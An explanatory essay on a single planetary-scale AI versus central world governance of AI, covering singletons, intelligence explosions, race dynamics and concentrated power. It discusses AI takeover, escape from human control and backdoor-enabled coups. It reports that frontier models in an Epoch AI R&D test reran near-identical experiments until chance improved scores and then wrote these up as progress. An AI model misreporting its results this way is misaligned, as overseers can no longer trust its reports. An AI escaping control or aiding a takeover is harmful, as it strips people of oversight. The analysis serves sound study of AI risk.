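# A Single Planetary-Scale AI and Central World Governance of AI: Safety, Strength and Concentrated Power

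## What "planetary-scale AI" can mean

Planetary-scale AI is an artificial intelligence system, or a set of systems under one control, that could shape events across the world with no effective rival. Nobody has built one, but some researchers expect that AI able to carry out its own research could one day far surpass all other systems. They disagree about what should happen before then. Some think the safest arrangement would be a single dominant system, or a single body that decides who can build such systems. Others think concentrating so much power would be the greatest danger.

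The phrase "planetary-scale" also has a less threatening sense. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, draws on the older idea of a "global brain", in which people, institutions, communication networks and machines together sense, learn and coordinate across the planet. A global brain of this kind has no central decision-maker, unlike the systems at issue in the debate over dominance.

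### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. This is a demanding standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they are excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between such a system and us might resemble the gap between us and frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI takes over the research that improves AI, leading to a period of very fast progress called an intelligence explosion. The same paper says the early stages of this are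 arguably visible already in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers.

Building such systems takes compute, which includes chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. A machine performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to perform that many.

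Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute and weights pose different problems for anyone who wants to control AI. Large data centres are expensive, use a lot of power and stay in one place, whereas weights are a file that a thief can copy. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

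Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues say they may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. In this sense, an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is well aligned with the dictator.

In a multipolar world, several independent states, companies or AI systems hold comparable power. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines one in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race and two strong competitors are one month behind. Whether such a world would stay multipolar depends on how much AI progress happens in a month.

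### A system, a project and an authority

Arguments about "one AI for the world" often confuse three things: an AI system that dominates the world, a project that alone builds the most capable AI, and a world authority that controls who may build it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, a 2026 paper, points out that developers mostly try to build one maximally powerful model, that the usual tests score models individually, and that most alignment research imagines humanity facing one superintelligent agent. The confusion comes partly from this focus on a single AI, which makes it natural to assume that a dominant system, a sole developer and a world authority always go together.

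A dominant AI system could emerge from competition among many projects, with no single project in charge. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the usual story: several developers race, one of them completes the first self-improving AGI, and that system improves fast enough to cripple rivals who were only slightly behind. The race might also end without any human authority. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

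A single project can succeed without its owner coming to dominate anything. The nearest historical case is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country to have one from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not use those years to take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, attributes this restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and doubts that a dominant AI would face the same barriers. That is a fair worry, but it concerns what the winner does with a lead, which is a separate question from whether it has one.

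In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Such a programme could combine American efforts in one project while Chinese laboratories continued to compete. Reaching AGI first would not necessarily be decisive either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists "not much" among the possible consequences. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope.

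Finally, an authority can exist without building any AI. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an agency that would restrict how widely companies deploy their most capable systems and set levels of security. Tracking compute and energy use would help the agency see who was building what. OpenAI wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The agency would not need to train a model to do this, and many companies could keep competing under its rules.

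Keeping the three apart matters because one can turn into another, and the argument is often about that change. Forethought worries that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. By default, the project's governing board would decide what its AI obeys. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more benign case, in which a project produces a system that does the work of an authority. An American company solves the main problems of alignment and builds a superhuman AI, which is then given the task of running a global monitoring regime to stop others from developing misaligned systems.

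### Bostrom's singleton

The most general term for a world with one power at the top is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, among which Bostrom counts taxation and the allocation of territory.

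The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman guardian meant to hold off more dangerous AI, would be such a machine.

Bostrom's stranger examples of a singleton have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency. A self-enforcing moral code could have the same effect. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate what a whole society does.

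A singleton could still contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies. At the other extreme, *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate one on coming to power. An AI that killed everyone and met no resistance would still fit the definition.

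Bostrom treats world government as only one kind of singleton. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach, because it would still have outside powers to deal with. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which separate powers each act in their own interest and all end up worse off. Bostrom adds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

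By this definition, a dominant AI system is a singleton, but a project becomes one only if it converts its technical lead into both of Bostrom's powers. An agency of the kind OpenAI proposed would have neither power, since it could not tax or redraw borders, and its most powerful members could presumably leave. Objections to a singleton therefore do not automatically apply to an AI agency, although an agency that could stop a determined great power from building superintelligence would come much closer to the definition.

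Bostrom also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and judged it more likely true than not. The historical evidence is a trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is weak support for a forecast because several rival powers have remained at every stage so far. Bostrom expected better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to create, and wider use of cryptography to make the centralised kinds harder to create.

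### What counts as safe, and what counts as strong

People who ask whether one dominant AI would be safe may have either of two dangers in mind. One is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The other is that the AI works exactly as intended, and the people who direct it use it to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both takeover by a misaligned AI and takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence among the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring.

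A human takeover using AI would not require a large conspiracy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of the debate, raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts the existing political or military authorities. An engineer or an intruder might gain that control through a backdoor, a hidden means of access planted in the system. In the extreme case, a single person would have millions of superintelligent systems helping to seize power. Those systems would count as one planetary-scale AI because the same person would control them all.

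A single system would have to avoid both dangers to be called safe, but reducing one can make the other worse. A perfectly obedient AI would remove the fear of a runaway AI, but it would also carry out its owner's every order without hesitation. An AI that refused to help a would-be tyrant would be safer against misuse, but it would have to disobey someone, and its makers would need some way to tell a principled refusal from the start of a loss of control.

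Strength has two parts as well. One is the ability to do more than rivals, for example in science or in cyberattack and defence. The other is the ability to keep order among them by preventing other AI systems and their owners from fighting, cheating or building something worse. A system can have the first without the second. America's nuclear monopoly gave it an enormous advantage in capability but did not prevent the Soviet bomb. Keeping order matters because competition is itself risky. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence could end in war or with one country overtaken by its rival, even without any loss of control over the machines.

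### Where things stand in December 2026

No single system dominates today. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies build competitive models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul thinks this range of companies makes China more resilient, since one or two failures would not remove it from the frontier. Having so many developers would also complicate any attempt to combine Chinese AI into a single project.

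Observers disagree about how far China trails. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, might push Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

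Public models are an incomplete guide to any of this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. The internal models are not superintelligent, since they do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but Mills's sources say they have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people would now keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and offer outsiders only products built on them. That might reduce the danger from public release, but it would also leave a handful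 of firms with abilities that nobody else could use directly.

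## How one AI project could overtake all the others

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself can still use it to build the next one. If the model is good at AI research, its successor will arrive sooner and be even better at research, and rivals without access to either will fall behind. Forethought's note on AGI and world government describes how this loop could continue until a single project could decide what happens to everyone else.

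### From a research lead to a world government

The argument assumes that alignment works and the AI reliably obeys somebody. The project has to write a constitution or specification for how its AI should behave. No such document can cover everything, so the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to settle unclear cases and make amendments. The board would then control the first AGI and whatever that AGI built.

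The next step is an intelligence explosion. The project could run as many copies of its AGI as its chips allowed and have them do the jobs of the people who design AI. Progress could then keep speeding up until the project had a superintelligence and its competitors did not. Forethought thinks such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The project might also prevent anyone else from building superintelligence and take control of the resources of space. Forethought admits that this is speculative.

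A project that could do all this would have a decisive strategic advantage. A company could top every benchmark and out-earn all its rivals without having one, because a government could still use the police against it. A state with the same lead could also fall short if another state had nuclear missiles.

The project could give up its advantage by publishing its models or handing the weights to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. If it kept control, it would be a world government that no treaty or vote had created. The argument has a large exception, since other actors might check the project quickly enough to stop it.

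### What a three-month lead is worth

How much time they would have depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Simple arithmetic helps with the first two. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months, and a follower traces the same path L months behind. The leader has doubled its capability L/T times since it was where the follower is now, so the ratio of their capabilities is 2^(L/T). For a follower three months behind, this ratio works out as follows.

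| Doubling time (T) | Leader's doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1/3 | 1.26 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| Half a month | 6 | 64 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row. At the slowest pace, the leader has an edge of about 25%, which a rival might make up with more chips or better engineers. At the fastest pace, the leader's edge is so large that the follower can hardly compete.

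The length of a burst of rapid progress matters because a short one leaves the leading project little time to pull ahead. Suppose each project's capability doubles every half month during its burst, and the follower's burst starts three months after the leader's. If each burst lasts one month, the leader gets four times ahead, and the follower draws level at the end of the fourth month. If each lasts six months, the leader is 64 times ahead by the end of the third month and keeps that lead until the end of the sixth. The follower then catches up by the end of the ninth month, unless the leader has used the time to stop it.

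Forethought uses "concentration" to mean the extent to which the explosion can happen inside the project. If a project has to keep buying chips from other companies, or electricity from a grid it doesn't own, outsiders can slow it down.

The ratio leaves out a lot. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that is eight times better at designing experiments would not be eight times better at winning a war. The formula also treats the follower's delay as fixed, but the delay could grow if the leader's AI sped up only the leader's research, or shrink if the follower copied the leader's methods. The ratio also excludes existing armies, factories and alliances.

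### Why a company is less likely to get there

Forethought considers three kinds of project: a private company, a single government and an international consortium. It thinks a company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own state starts with far more hard power. The state can monitor the company and, once it sees how powerful the company is becoming, take it over or threaten to. Forethought expects the state to do this, resulting in a hastily set up government project.

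A government project has no such authority above it at home. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply components for making chips, until the leader shared its model weights. A consortium would be even harder to restrain, since it would have more hard power and fewer enemies outside it. It could also contain the whole chip supply chain. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026), a forum version of the same note, lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to that chain. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a company, because it thinks the coalition would govern better if it ended up governing. MacAskill and rosehadshar concede that pushing for a government-led project might concentrate power further, since governments face fewer checks than companies.

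The case against the company overtaking all the others depends on its government noticing the intelligence explosion in time. That seems likely if the explosion takes a year, but much less certain if it takes a few weeks and happens in models the company has not released.

### How much AI research AI can do

Agents already do much of the daily work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents still did less than people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic attributes only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions to humans. However, these figures measure activity, and a lab's progress may not increase in proportion to its activity.

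Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference between the two estimates does not necessarily mean Anthropic is pulling away from other developers, because earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have understated their abilities.

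Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government that relied on published evidence couldn't check it either. Some independent evidence does support an acceleration. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

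The METR report had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have historically. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. All of them now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Because they relied on METR more than on any other source, their forecast is mostly based on the same redacted evidence and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

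*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. On eight AI research problems, the model under test described the experiments it wanted, and the same separate coding agent carried them out in every run. Each run had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and their best attempt on each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

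That efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling only every 14 months before then. The quality of the final results, measured against the experts and regardless of how much computing time a model used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at reaching good solutions is improving much faster than their ability to find excellent ones. A leader that was ahead only in speed would save time and chips, but its rivals could still reach the same discoveries by using more of both.

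The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them or in about 1,600 further experiments. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

AI did worse in a test with a much larger budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to devise a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got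 a better score by chance, then presented the results as progress in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had probably met the human method in their training data, still failed to match it.

So in autumn 2026 the loop still needed people to supply new ideas and catch false claims. That may well change, since Owen and Bye themselves describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

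Even complete automation would not guarantee an explosion. Each doubling in the efficiency of AI software makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Suppose a doubling multiplies the AI's research output by 2^m, and the next doubling takes 2^b times as much research as the last. If m is larger than b, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, even with no new chips. If b is larger, each doubling takes longer.

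Nobody knows which is larger. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model as it stood in August, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments was enough to produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that a trend measured on single chips also holds for the leading labs' enormous experiments.

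They also tried an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of how much a gain in general ability must raise research effort before progress sustains itself. The threshold is about 17% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect at about 9%. Better choice of experiments could close the gap, but only for some plausible values of the model's other parameters and only if AI ran the whole lab. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, and experiments took more than about 30%, progress would not sustain itself.

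Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it. That seems right. The models give different results because their inputs differ, and a forecaster can predict either explosive progress or progress that fizzles out by changing one uncertain number.

### What could keep the others in the race

The gaps between AI developers are still small enough for followers to matter. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. If all capabilities doubled every three months, as efficiency does on TasteVal, a follower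 three months behind would have half the leader's capability, and one six months behind would have a quarter. The true gap may be larger, because both estimates leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

Tasks that AI cannot speed up could keep the gap from widening. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of research instantaneous and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Research would then go ten times faster and no more, however capable the AI becomes. A nine-month doubling time would shrink to just under a month, and a three-month lead would be a large but steady advantage, a factor of about ten.

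Chips and experiments are the most likely limits. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments, and adds that other bottlenecks may be invisible because they aren't slowing anything down yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR has so far found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns at Anthropic. These observations are compatible because the first is about limits that could appear later.

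A chip shortage would slow the leading AI project, but it might slow its rivals more. Demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the same list. A Chinese project with the same ideas as an American one could therefore still fall behind because it lacked the computing power to use them.

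Copying is a quicker way to catch up. A follower can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs or steal the model weights. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a fully automated AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too. But if the leader's capability doubles every month, a thief who only runs the stolen copy will have one-eighth of the leader's capability three months after the theft. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or have enough chips to run its own intelligence explosion.

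Rival states could also threaten war or a chip embargo, as Forethought describes, and some strategists would make threats of sabotage a standing policy. These responses are dangerous, and Forethought warns that countries afraid of a world government might steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes to prevent one. Rivals would also have to act early. In the six-month explosion described above, a rival that took three months to recognise what was happening would then face a project 64 times as capable as its own.

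## Why some argue for a single AI or a single authority

Fear of falling behind gives every AI project a reason to hurry, and hurried projects may skimp on safety. Some writers conclude that the world would be safer with only one project, or with one authority over all of them. They also worry about technologies that would let one person or state devastate civilisation, and about risky steps that any one of many people could take and that would affect everyone.

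### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore causes a disaster one time in five, however careful the other teams were.

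Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum skill level, µ, is large, because the teams then tend to be so far apart in skill that cutting safety rarely changes the winner.

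The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With n equally cautious teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, where s is the shared level of safety and e is the enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and the teams take full precautions only if µ is at least en.

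Setting µ to 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, and since its own recklessness matters only if it wins, it has little reason to be careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable will therefore take almost no precautions. Openness about who is ahead, which many plans for oversight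 would require, could make a race more dangerous while it lasts. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

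The model supports reducing hostility between teams as much as it supports merging projects. With µ at 2 and no information, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 take full precautions, as do two teams that hate each other. A sole team would also be perfectly safe in the model, but only because the model assumes that anyone who isn't rushed can achieve total safety. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a monopoly might build a dangerous one more slowly.

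### Technologies that could devastate civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Nuclear weapons are grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked and many cities would have been destroyed.

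Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

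Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | How devastation comes about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | States or other powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive | Global governance that can restrain them |
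| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
| Hidden danger (Type 0) | A technology causes a catastrophe that nobody intended or foresaw | More caution from everyone able to use it |

AI could create more than one of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes. An AI that anyone could download and use to learn how to make a pandemic virus would resemble "easy nukes". A race to superintelligence looks more like a "safe first strike", because Bostrom includes gambles in that category. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would.

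His case for worldwide policing rests on the few people whom no punishment would deter from mass killing. He thinks it plausible that there are more than one in a million of them, which would be over 8,000 people today. Persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because the range of possible harm is so wide. A new technology might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and nobody knows in advance which.

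Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A pandemic could begin in a single country that refused to take part, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, so the policing would need global governance. The system would also have to be ready in advance, because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack.

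This argument concerns what would be needed if the hypothesis were true. Bostrom does not say whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He concedes that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try something better. The case for building such powers is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he gives no numerical probability.

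Strengthening governments' control at home without restraining them abroad could also be worse than doing neither, because it might make a first strike more likely. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Bostrom favours a gentler measure, slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he expects it to buy time rather than remove a lasting vulnerability.

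He cites the Cold War to argue for global governance. Both superpowers fully recognised the threat of annihilation for decades, yet they managed only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that voluntary cooperation can fail when the stakes are enormous, but equally good evidence that states in such a position won't readily hand their weapons to a world authority.

### When the most optimistic decides

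Things can go wrong even when nobody is malicious or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which everyone wants the best for the world and anyone can act alone. Until the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

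Suppose that five AI companies could each release a new system that would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each company estimates the value independently, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. This happens only if the company overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 58%. With ten companies, it is 82%. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

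The companies in this example are unselfish and their estimates are correct on average, but the highest estimate decides the outcome. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, except that the lowest estimate decides. If a project had a true value of +1 and any of five members of a world body could block it, there would be a 58% chance that at least one did. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes may reflect such errors as well as national interests.

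Sensible actors could allow for the curse by demanding better evidence when others can act too. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, calculates how much this would help when deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A rational author would realise that the decision matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence suggests they think the paper is harmful. Suppose there are 15 possible authors, whose private impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper appears with 99% probability. If they reason as the post describes, an author with a favourable impression writes only about 15% of the time, and by the post's formula the probability falls to about 43%. That is still high, and real people may not reason so carefully.

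Existing institutions deal with many cases of the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. The chemist should usually pass it on, because it will go through years of testing. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

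Another objection is that many advances in history came from people who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The objection is also weaker for steps that nobody can undo, and releasing a misaligned superintelligence would probably be one.

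Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI, where the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. But they also describe a more hopeful case, in which one state learns how to align a superintelligence and shares the method. Other states would probably adopt it, since no state benefits when its rivals lose control of their AI. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Having many independent researchers makes a reckless release more likely, but it may also make this kind of discovery more likely.

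### The race to become the single power

A government that found these arguments convincing might decide to become the single power itself. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for a lead in AI. He argued that it could then use part of that lead to work on alignment, and oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model partly supports this plan, because in it a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But the lead in the model comes from luck, while a real government would have to build one as its rivals watched.

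Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. Those who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Good security would increase this risk, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the research.

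The United States could escape this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Avoiding war would not make the project safe. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. That speed would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the AI stayed under control, whoever commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country.

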